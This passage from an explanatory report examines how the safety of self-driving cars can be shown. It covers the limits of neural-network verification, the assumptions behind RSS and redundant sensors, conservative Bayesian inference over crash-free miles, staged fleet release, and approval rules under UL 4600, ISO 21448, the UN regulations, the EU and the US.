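These results are encouraging, but a certificate from this method does not prove that the car stays in its lane, because the test averages the steering change over the whole road. On the arterial, an error of ten times the limit at 13 consecutive positions would pass if there were no error elsewhere. By the paper's formula, that error would take the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds if nothing corrected it.

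This weakness seems to matter in the paper's data. On the arterial, the network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. At the full strength used on those laps, its average steering change was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun, and it exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues interpret the intermediate results as failures "between the test cases", but nobody drove the car at those strengths, and exceeding the limit there cannot explain why the car left its lane at full strength.

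The calculation itself also relied on driving data. The limit depends on how long a steering error lasts before it is corrected or takes the car out of its lane, and the researchers set this time at 1.85 seconds by observing when simulated laps on the highway began to fail.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The steering networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons of the main type. Ghalan and colleagues trained small networks because larger ones take more computation to verify.

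Much larger networks appear in the field's annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark with an image classifier of 138 million parameters. The task is to determine whether changing an image's pixels, from a single pixel to all 150,528, can make the network misclassify it. That property is much easier to state than "never steer into a cyclist". For vision transformers, a more complex design, the benchmark's organisers cut the networks down to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

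Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural-network verification "an open problem". The 2026 competition kept the 138-million-parameter classifier and added a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, with one network and 50 problems. The tools are improving quickly. Researchers at Stony Brook University took second place with a tool they created in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the calculation over several processors to verify larger networks.

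The competition also shows that a proof may not hold on the computer in the car. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Very close to a limit, rounding can decide whether a property holds, and Ladner and colleagues found no rule that settles every such case.

A check on a single output also doesn't cover how that output affects later ones. A small steering error changes the next image, which changes the next command. Verifying this loop is a separate task from verifying the network alone, as Sasaki (2026) explains in the report on a companion competition.

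Ghalan and colleagues argue that the method is limited by the difficulty of describing disturbances mathematically, rather than of computing the bounds. Their own difficulties support the claim about describing disturbances. A standard formula for fog closely matched the look of simulated fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's version. Photographs of real streets in good and bad weather came from separate drives, so they differed in more than the weather. The researchers therefore used blends of simulated images, and it is unknown whether these cover real fog.

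Network size is also still a limit, since researchers had to choose small networks. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that verification works only for networks of modest size and that realistic sensors are hard to model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that formal verification is much less developed than benchmark testing for complete end-to-end driving systems.

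### Where the proofs stop

These proofs all start from a description of the world, and each kind of mistake in that description requires a different measurement.

| Assumption | How it fails | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows where other road users are | A sensor misses a cyclist or misplaces a stopped car | Detection and position errors on real sensor data |
| The car can brake and steer as assumed | Wet leaves, ice or worn tyres | Braking and grip on real surfaces |
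| Others stay within the assumed limits | The car ahead brakes harder, or a child runs out faster | Behaviour of real road users |
| The rules cover every hazard | A closed lane or a flooded street | Incidents in real traffic, including unexpected kinds |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which a small perception error can lead a car to make the wrong decision about braking. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and a vehicle stands 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s² or more, but if it is on the roadside, the car can drive on. The two positions may be only five metres apart, just over 3% of the distance to the vehicle. The small modular car in the reality-gap experiments failed similarly because its sensor sometimes detected obstacles too late.

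**Braking.** Suppose the car in the RSS example keeps its 40.4-metre gap but can brake at only 3 m/s² because the road is wet. If the car ahead makes an emergency stop, the worst case is a collision at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

RSS treats a pedestrian much like a slow vehicle. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of at most 2 m/s², a person standing in a residential street needs a clear radius of only 50 centimetres. But people can accelerate faster, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves cite an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt. The rules also let the car assume a maximum speed for a child hidden behind a parked car. If the child runs out faster, the car may hit the child without breaking a rule. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports criticism that the model's assumptions about other road users may be too simple for mixed traffic.

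A proof that a car keeps its distance from every other vehicle does not guarantee that it will stay out of closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars entered before their November recall. Engineers can add a rule about closed lanes, but they first have to learn of the problem some other way.

### Whether redundant sensors need less data

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that their proof depends on perception, and they want dangerous sensing errors to happen less than once in a billion hours. Testing such a rate directly is impractical, so they propose building three sensing systems on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar, and determining whether a situation is dangerous by majority vote.

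A wrong decision then requires at least two systems to be wrong at once. Suppose the probability that a system misses a danger is at most p, and so is the probability that it raises a false alarm. Suppose also any two systems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. The probability of a dangerous error is then at most 6cp².

With c equal to 1, reaching one in a billion requires p to be about 1.3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, each system would need about 230,000 hours of data without an error, whereas testing the combination directly would need 3 billion. Developers could collect these hours with human drivers and replay them to each new version of the perception software, so this part of the validation would need no self-driving miles.

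The saving comes entirely from the assumption about c. Suppose two systems each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸. But if all failures happen in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of driving, each system fails at a rate of 10⁻² per hour in the rain. Both then fail in 10⁻⁴ of rainy hours, or 10⁻⁶ of all hours. That is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence, even though neither system affects the other and both passed their separate tests.

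Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect a small c. Rain and fog affect cameras but hardly affect radar, while metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Bad weather affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that are not there. These are good reasons to use different sensors, but they do not address causes of failure that the systems might share, such as an error in a map, a knock that shifts several sensors, or an unusual object missing from all the systems' training data.

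Measuring c directly saves no testing time. To show with 95% confidence that the second system fails in no more than one in 10,000 of the hours in which the first fails, a developer must observe about 30,000 failures of the first system with no joint failure. If the first system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, this takes 300 million hours, the same time needed to test the pair directly for a rate of 10⁻⁸.

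Developers can do better by testing each kind of condition separately. In the example, tests in heavy rain would quickly show that both systems fail there a hundred times as often as average. A developer could then include that risk in the calculation or keep the cars off the road in heavy rain. This covers only the shared causes of failure that the developer has thought of. Redundancy probably makes the car safer against other shared causes too, but the figure of 10⁻⁸ remains an assumption.

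### Checking assumptions instead of counting deaths

Defenders of formal methods can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a proof replaces a question about deaths, which are very rare, with questions about braking, reaction times and measurement errors, which engineers can observe far more often.

Suppose a vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop once every 10,000 miles, and the self-driving car always keeps its RSS gap. If its brakes fall short of the assumed 4 m/s² in fewer than one in 1,000 of these stops, and the other assumptions hold, it will run into the vehicle ahead less than once in 10 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that the brakes are this reliable takes 3,000 hard stops without a shortfall. A million miles of recorded traffic would contain about 100 emergency stops, enough to estimate reasonably well how common they are. Showing the same crash rate by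 driving alone would take 30 million miles without such a crash.

The test stops have to resemble real emergencies. Emergency stops are probably more common in rain, when brakes also perform worse, so 3,000 stops on a dry track would give a bound that is too low. This is the same exposure problem, but on a scale a developer can manage.

The advantage shrinks for very strict bounds. At 25 miles per hour, the car in the example has to make an emergency stop every 400 hours. If every resulting crash were fatal, a limit of one death per billion hours would allow the brakes to fall short in only one of every 2.5 million stops. Showing this would take 7.5 million test stops, which is far less testing than 3 billion hours of driving but still more than any test track could carry out.

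Perception error is harder to treat this way. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction, which derives a limit on future errors from a sample of past ones. If a developer measures 999 independent errors in a car's distance estimates, the next error has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being larger than all of them, provided it comes from the same conditions. The developer can then use the largest error in a proof about the controller.

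Waite and colleagues point out that using a single error limit for all situations can make the guarantee drastically conservative. If a camera misjudges distance by up to 10 metres for faraway cars but by only half a metre for near ones, a car that always allows for 10 metres could hardly move in a queue. The researchers therefore let the limit depend on the state of the system, and obtained tighter guarantees on "mountain car", a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill.

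*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the requirement that conditions stay the same. It criticises guarantees that depend on rigid assumptions such as bounded errors, and proposes one that adapts when conditions during use differ from those in the validation data. Here too, the tests used mountain car and an artificial example, so these results are still far from a guarantee for driving on city streets.

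Conformal prediction also requires large samples for rare errors. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, a one-in-a-billion limit takes about a billion independent measurements. Pedestrians whom the software never detects are a worse problem, because there is no distance estimate to check for error. The developer has to count these missed pedestrians, which requires another source showing that they were there.

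The reply therefore works best for physical quantities that engineers can measure often and accurately, such as braking, grip, computing delay and the behaviour of the vehicle ahead. It also works for perception when the target is moderate, such as one missed pedestrian in 10,000, but not for very rare perception failures, failures that several sensors share, or hazards nobody has listed.

Those unlisted hazards bring back the mileage problem, as the reality gap does for simulation. The human benchmark allows 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If failures of the listed assumptions cause 0.59 of those, unlisted hazards can cause no more than 0.5. To show that they stay within this limit, a developer with no prior confidence that the list is complete would need about 600 million miles of real driving without a death from an unlisted cause.

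## Combining road miles with other evidence

An assessor with no prior confidence in a car needs hundreds of millions of crash-free miles before accepting a strict bound on its crash rate. Few assessors start with no confidence, because before road testing, engineers have usually simulated the car, driven it on a track, checked its perception against recordings and perhaps proved part of its braking logic correct. This evidence makes some crash rates more plausible than others, though it doesn't give a trustworthy rate by itself. Bayesian statistics can combine it with the road miles.

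An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. The road record then raises the probability of rates that fit it and lowers the probability of the others. Such a complete prior is hard to justify. An assessor might reasonably be 90% confident that a car is very safe, but could hardly say how likely its death rate is to lie between three and four per billion miles. When a test ends without a failure, the result can depend on these details of the prior.

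A common shortcut is to assume, before any testing, that every failure rate per mile is equally likely. This prior implies a 99% probability that a car kills someone at least once every 100 miles, though it looks neutral. Under it, showing that a car matches the human death rate takes 275 million failure-free miles, almost exactly the RAND figure.

### The least favourable prior

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid the complete prior with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. It works as follows:

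1. The developer sets a target failure rate ε, stricter than the bound p that the test has to support.
2. The assessor states only θ, the prior confidence that the car meets the target.
3. The method considers every prior that agrees with θ and finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the bound after the test.
4. The assessor reports that lowest confidence, c.

For a test of n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior has just two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at the target, although a car that meets the target could be much better, because a car at the target gets the least credit for a clean record. It puts the rest just above p. A car with that rate breaks the bound, but by so little that it has the best chance of passing the test. The result is

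c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the target is 100 times safer, or about one death in 9 billion miles. If θ is 0.9, then out of 1,000 car designs, 900 would meet the target and 100 would be slightly worse than human drivers. If each design drives 69 million miles, about 893 of the 900 and 47 of the 100 would finish without a death. Of those 940 designs, 95% would meet the target.

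Solving for the mileage gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The table shows how many failure-free miles this formula requires for 95% confidence that the car matches the human death rate. The 69 million and 476 million figures match the published results.

| Prior confidence θ | Target 100 times safer than human drivers | Target twice as safe |
|---|---|---|
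| 0.1 | 476 million | 943 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 540 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million | 286 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 137 million |

With the stricter target, an assessor who thinks the car has an even chance of meeting it needs about as many miles as RAND calculated. A sceptic needs more, and an assessor who is already 95% confident needs none. The required mileage is very sensitive to this initial confidence, θ. A developer who persuades the assessor to raise θ from 80% to 90% avoids 75 million miles of driving.

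No mileage can support a bound tighter than the target. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably no higher than ε, which is consistent with a prior in which every good car has a rate of exactly ε. Under this prior, the probability of a rate below half of ε is zero before the test, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. To claim a tighter bound, the assessor would need a separate reason to believe the rate is lower. Bounds only slightly looser than the target require many miles because the formula divides by p − ε, which is then very small.

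The reduction in required miles is easier to use when the stakes are lower. For a farm vehicle with a bound of one failure per 1,000 miles, a target ten times stricter, and θ of 0.9, the formula requires about 830 failure-free miles instead of 3,000.

### What could justify 90% confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest first estimating what fraction of similar past systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no safety faults. The assessor would then lower this fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again if the system ran in simulation without failures.

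They put most weight on separate safety subsystems, which monitor the main driving software and do something simple when they detect danger, such as stopping the car. If a subsystem contains no neural networks, engineers can verify it with the methods they use for conventional safety software. That would be a better basis for confidence than anything now available for the main software.

A subsystem that correctly executes a stop still has to recognise when to stop. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) that hazards may be hard to detect and resolve. They add that nobody can measure a monitor's effectiveness separately from the car it monitors, because different driving software gets into different kinds of dangerous situations. A monitor that catches 99% of one system's dangerous decisions may catch far fewer of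 another's.

The historical argument is also hard to make at this level of safety. An assessor relying on history alone would need 29 earlier systems, all of which met the target, to show with 95% confidence that nine in ten similar systems meet it. Confirming that a single system meets a target of one death in 9 billion miles takes 27.5 billion failure-free miles. No such history exists, so a θ of 0.9 for this target is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. Zhao and colleagues say that more investigation is needed into how to support strong enough prior beliefs. In the December 2025 online discussion of the RAND study, Strigini, a co-author of the method, wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

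Zhao and colleagues advise against deriving θ directly from a fall in the rate at which safety drivers take over. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss real dangers. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and react later, so takeovers can become rarer without the car becoming safer. And a falling trend over many versions doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement. Developers could use the trend to help set a prior if they removed the needless takeovers from the data, added the missed dangers, and showed that high-confidence predictions from such trends had usually been right.

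### What a single death does

The savings depend on nobody dying during the test. If one person dies, the mileage required at θ = 0.9 rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with the 435 million that RAND calculated for a test with one death.

The reason is again the least favourable prior. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines occasionally fail. After a death, the least favourable prior moves the good cars from the target to this floor, where a death is almost impossible. The death is therefore strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones, and only a very long run without another death can outweigh it. Raising the floor to one death in 10¹² miles reduces the requirement to about 920 million miles. An assessor therefore has to consider the best plausible car as well as the target, although the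 choice of floor makes no practical difference until a death occurs.

The result also depends on which deaths the assessor counts. Other drivers will sometimes crash into a car that is driving perfectly, so a target of one death in 9 billion miles is plausible only for deaths that the car causes. Waymo's 271 million miles probably include at least one fatal crash. If that crash counts, this method does not show that the fleet's death rate is at or below the human rate, even with θ at 0.9. If the assessor counts only deaths that the cars caused, and there were none, the fleet has driven far enough to show this, but the human benchmark needs the same adjustment.

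### New software and new cities

Zhao and colleagues extend their method so that an old version's miles still count in part after a software update. The assessor states a second probability, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city, where φ is the probability that driving is no more dangerous for the car there than in the old city.

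The least favourable prior now has three cases:

| Case | Prior probability | With θ = 0.9, φ = 0.99 | With θ = 0.9, φ = 0.8 | Clean miles that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are exactly at the target | φ + θ − 1 | 89% | 70% | Hardly any |
| Both versions are just worse than the bound | 1 − θ | 10% | 10% | Old and new |
| The old version is almost perfect, the new one just worse than the bound | 1 − φ | 1% | 20% | New only |

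After n₁ clean miles with the old version and n₂ with the new one, the confidence that the new version meets the bound is G/(G + B + W), where

- G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n₁+n₂)
- B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n₁+n₂)
- W = (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n₂

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, W is zero and the old version's miles count in full. In that case, after 69 million clean miles with the old version, the new version needs no road testing to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human death rate. If the assessor is only 99% certain that it is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million.

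The last result looks paradoxical. The new version is probably no worse than the old one and has the old one's driving history as evidence, yet it needs more than twice the 69 million miles that the old version needed with no history.

The two tests start from different levels of confidence. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the target, but has to infer a confidence level for the new one. Because the old version may have missed the target and the new one may be worse than the old, that level is only 70%. A car tested from scratch with a prior confidence of 70% would need about 194 million miles, so the old miles save only about 20 million.

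The old version's miles shorten the new test so little because they cannot reduce the doubt about the update. If the old version was almost perfect and the update ruined it, we would still expect the old version to have a clean record. At φ = 0.8, no amount of old driving reduces the new test below about 160 million miles, and a very long clean record makes it longer. After 10 billion clean miles, the old version looks better than its target, so the calculation gives more weight to the possibility that it was almost perfect and the update ruined it. The new version then needs about 260 million test miles.

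An assessor who has checked the new version as thoroughly as the old one can avoid this by directly stating a prior confidence in the new version. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) add such a statement for both settings in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. Their example is a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will continue in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of its driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, and they use this difference to motivate 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario helps less.

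Comparing 14% with 9% supports the claim that summer is easier, but it does not by itself give the 90% figure. Summer may bring fewer wet roads but more children on bicycles, and the car might handle rain well and bicycles badly. A developer who moved from summer to winter could not make the same argument.

It is unclear what could make an assessor 99% sure that a software update did no harm. Developers can rerun recorded drives and simulations on both versions, but replay is least reliable where the two versions drive differently, and retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check. At Waymo's present 4 million miles a week, the 19 million miles needed if the assessor is 99% sure take about five weeks, while the 170 million needed at 80% take about ten months. Even if each of twelve monthly updates has only a 1% chance of making the car worse, the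 chance that at least one does could be as high as 12%.

### Failure records that leave out detail

A conservative calculation protects the assessor only if it estimates the right quantity and uses all the relevant data. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for a car's average failure rate differs from the least favourable prior for confidence in a bound. An assessor who uses the first prior to calculate confidence in a bound will overestimate that confidence.

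Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem in failure records. They consider a monitor that checks each decision the driving software makes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor fails if it allows a dangerous decision or intervenes when there is no danger. A coarse record shows only that the monitor failed, while a detailed one shows which kind of failure occurred.

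The amount of detail in the record makes no difference if the monitor never fails, but after one failure it can greatly change how many correct decisions are needed to restore confidence. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in 9 billion. The monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions, then fails once. With a coarse record, about 10 billion further correct decisions restore the assessor's 95% confidence in the earlier bound. With a detailed record, it takes about 10 trillion if the assessor sets a minimum rate for each kind of failure. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the total failure rate, no number of correct decisions is enough.

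This last result comes from a prior in which a good monitor makes only one of the two kinds of error. Suppose a good monitor sometimes intervenes needlessly but never allows a dangerous decision. A single dangerous decision that gets through then proves that the monitor is not good. A coarse record doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so the failure could have been a needless intervention, and the calculation yields more confidence in the monitor than the full facts would justify.

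An assessor who knows that two failures occurred but not what kind they were can calculate the confidence for each possibility (two missed dangers, two needless interventions, or one of each) and use the lowest of the three.

The numbers deserve less weight than the warning, because Salako and Muhammad chose them for illustration and did not connect the monitor's errors to crashes. Few engineers would believe that a monitor can never make one kind of mistake, and ruling out that possibility changes "never" to a very large but finite number.

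To produce detailed records, someone also has to decide whether the car would have crashed if the monitor hadn't made it brake. Engineers usually simulate the drive without the intervention, so the gap between simulation and reality can introduce errors into the failure record.

Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens when failures may come in clusters. If the assessor is certain that decisions are independent, confidence keeps rising as the system runs without failures, but with any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and eventually falls toward zero. A very long failure-free run might mean that the monitor has stayed in easy conditions where it rarely fails, and that a cluster of failures is still to come.

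### Letting a fleet grow in stages

Even 69 million miles is too far for a developer to drive before starting service. Bishop and colleagues instead begin with a more modest claim, replacing the bound on the failure rate with a claim about a limited period, such as a 90% probability that a fleet will have no accident due to its self-driving functions in the next year. A small fleet covers little distance in a year, so this claim needs much less evidence. If the year passes without such an accident, the miles driven support a claim about a larger fleet or a longer period.

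Aircraft makers already depend on this reasoning, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). By then, the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Those tests could not show that the type would fly safely for its whole life, but combined with evidence from development, they could support confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft were in service. Experience from those six months then supported confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

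Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no fault that can cause a serious crash, and makes no assumption about how often a faulty car would crash. If the fleet then drives a million miles without causing a serious crash, the probability of one in the next million miles is at most 2.6%. The worst case is a faulty car that crashes about once every 1.4 million miles, because a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a rarer one would probably not appear soon. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no earlier opinion of the system, would put the probability at 50%.

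Bishop and colleagues use the term *confidence horizon* for the distance a fleet can drive before the probability of a mishap reaches an agreed limit. With a limit of 1%, the horizon in this example is about 290,000 miles. If the fleet keeps driving a million miles a year, it reaches the horizon in three and a half months, or in less than two if the developer doubles the fleet. Every mile without a mishap extends the horizon, so a regulator could let the fleet grow only as fast as its record allows.

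Staged release does not protect people in the first stage, because no crash-free miles yet support the safety claim. In the example, the worst-case probability of a crash at the very start is 10%, however short the first stage is, because the car might have a fault that appears almost at once. Developers can reduce this risk with safety drivers, low speeds and simple routes, but the first passengers and pedestrians still bear the consequences if the prior confidence was misplaced.

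The risks of successive stages also add up, so ten stages with a 1% limit each could together carry a risk of nearly 10%. The horizon applies to the software version that drove the miles, so after an update the developer has to justify reusing them.

The method suits some vehicles much better than others. Bishop and colleagues contrast cars for millions of private buyers, which would drive everywhere in unpredictable traffic, with machines such as a heavy truck in an open mine. The truck has a limited task in a protected place and changes less often. A robotaxi in a few mapped districts falls between the two. Its developer can slow the fleet's growth, which may be harder for a company selling cars to the public.

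### What approval rules accept

Regulators in other industries have handled the same shortage of statistical evidence in different ways. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities check that makers followed high-quality practices, rather than asking them to show statistically that software faults are rare enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach is easier to satisfy because a single protection system in a power station usually has a less extreme target.

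Rules for self-driving vehicles mostly call for a *safety case*, a structured argument in which the manufacturer states its safety claims and supports them with evidence. That evidence can include road miles, simulations and proofs.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, describes what a safety case should address. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that it encourages using evidence from operation, and Bishop and colleagues add that manufacturers should keep updating the case with feedback from the road. The standard does not set a failure rate that every vehicle must meet or a distance that every fleet must drive.

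The standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot distinguish a white lorry from the sky. It complements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO 21448 as a framework for arguing that such dangers pose no unreasonable risk. It calls for design measures, verification, validation and continued work once the vehicle is in service. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion and has to defend it.

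#### The United Nations rules

The rules approved in June 2026 exist in two legal forms because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which the parties established on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the proceedings. The consensus vote included the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Japan. Each country still has to write the regulation into its own law. The other form is UN Regulation No. 185, which works through official approval of vehicle types. It is not yet in force because the objection period set by the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027.

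GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system and a safety case, as well as simulation, track tests and road tests. Road tests are therefore compulsory, but only as one part of the evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft relies on the safety case instead of prescribing a single performance figure.

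The safety case must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This standard sets no numerical threshold. It is more demanding than matching the average driver and harder to test, because no crash rate exists for competent and careful drivers alone. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this level of safety. Two manufacturers could therefore use different numbers to meet the same standard.

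#### The European Union

The European Commission's 2022 regulation comes closest to a numerical bound. A footnote suggests that one death per 10 million hours of operation could serve as a criterion for bringing a system to market. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and these details come from the 2022 text.

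Road testing alone would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate the suggested rate with 95% confidence, which would take RAND's fleet of 100 cars 34 years. If other evidence already gave 90% confidence that the vehicle met a target 100 times stricter, conservative Bayesian inference would still require about 7.5 million hours. An authority that approves a vehicle sooner is relying on other evidence, even if no one has quantified the confidence it provides.

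The regulation sets out what that evidence should be. The authority assesses the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management, tests the most relevant traffic scenarios, checks whether the simulations are credible, and reviews the process for reporting problems in service. It verifies the manufacturer's documents through targeted spot checks rather than repeating all the work.

Some of the scenario requirements resemble conditional guarantees. If another vehicle cuts in at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds. This figure is for a car that starts to brake after 0.1 seconds, reaches full braking 0.3 seconds later, and then slows at 6 m/s². For a vehicle with standing passengers, which must brake more gently, the limit is 3.63 seconds. A manufacturer that uses different assumptions must document them and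 support them with data from vehicles in service.

The table compares the standards and rules described so far.

| Rule | Road tests | Simulation | Audit or review | Numerical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Accepted as evidence, no set distance | Accepted as evidence | Independent assessment of the safety case | None |
| ISO 21448 | One of several ways to validate | One of several ways to validate | Review before release | Chosen by the manufacturer |
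| UN rules of June 2026 | Required, alongside track tests | Required | Safety management system and safety case | None; "competent and careful" driver |
| EU regulation of 2022 | Scenario tests, no set distance | Accepted if credible | Audit of safety management | Indicative: one death per 10 million hours |

#### The United States and the United Kingdom

American federal law lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without government approval before sale. None of those standards sets a crash rate or a test distance for self-driving systems. The federal regulator relies mainly on evidence gathered after sale, from crash reports, investigations and recalls. This may change as the country decides how to apply the United Nations rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the regulator sent the UN working group an outline in October 2026 with possible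 chapters on safety cases, validation and driverless deployment.

States can add their own conditions. California uses a form of staged release, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The state does not calculate a confidence horizon, so officials have to judge whether a company's record is good enough for the next permit.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". It sets no failure rate or minimum test mileage, and leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations and a statement of safety principles. The government can therefore still decide how much of the evidence must come from British roads.
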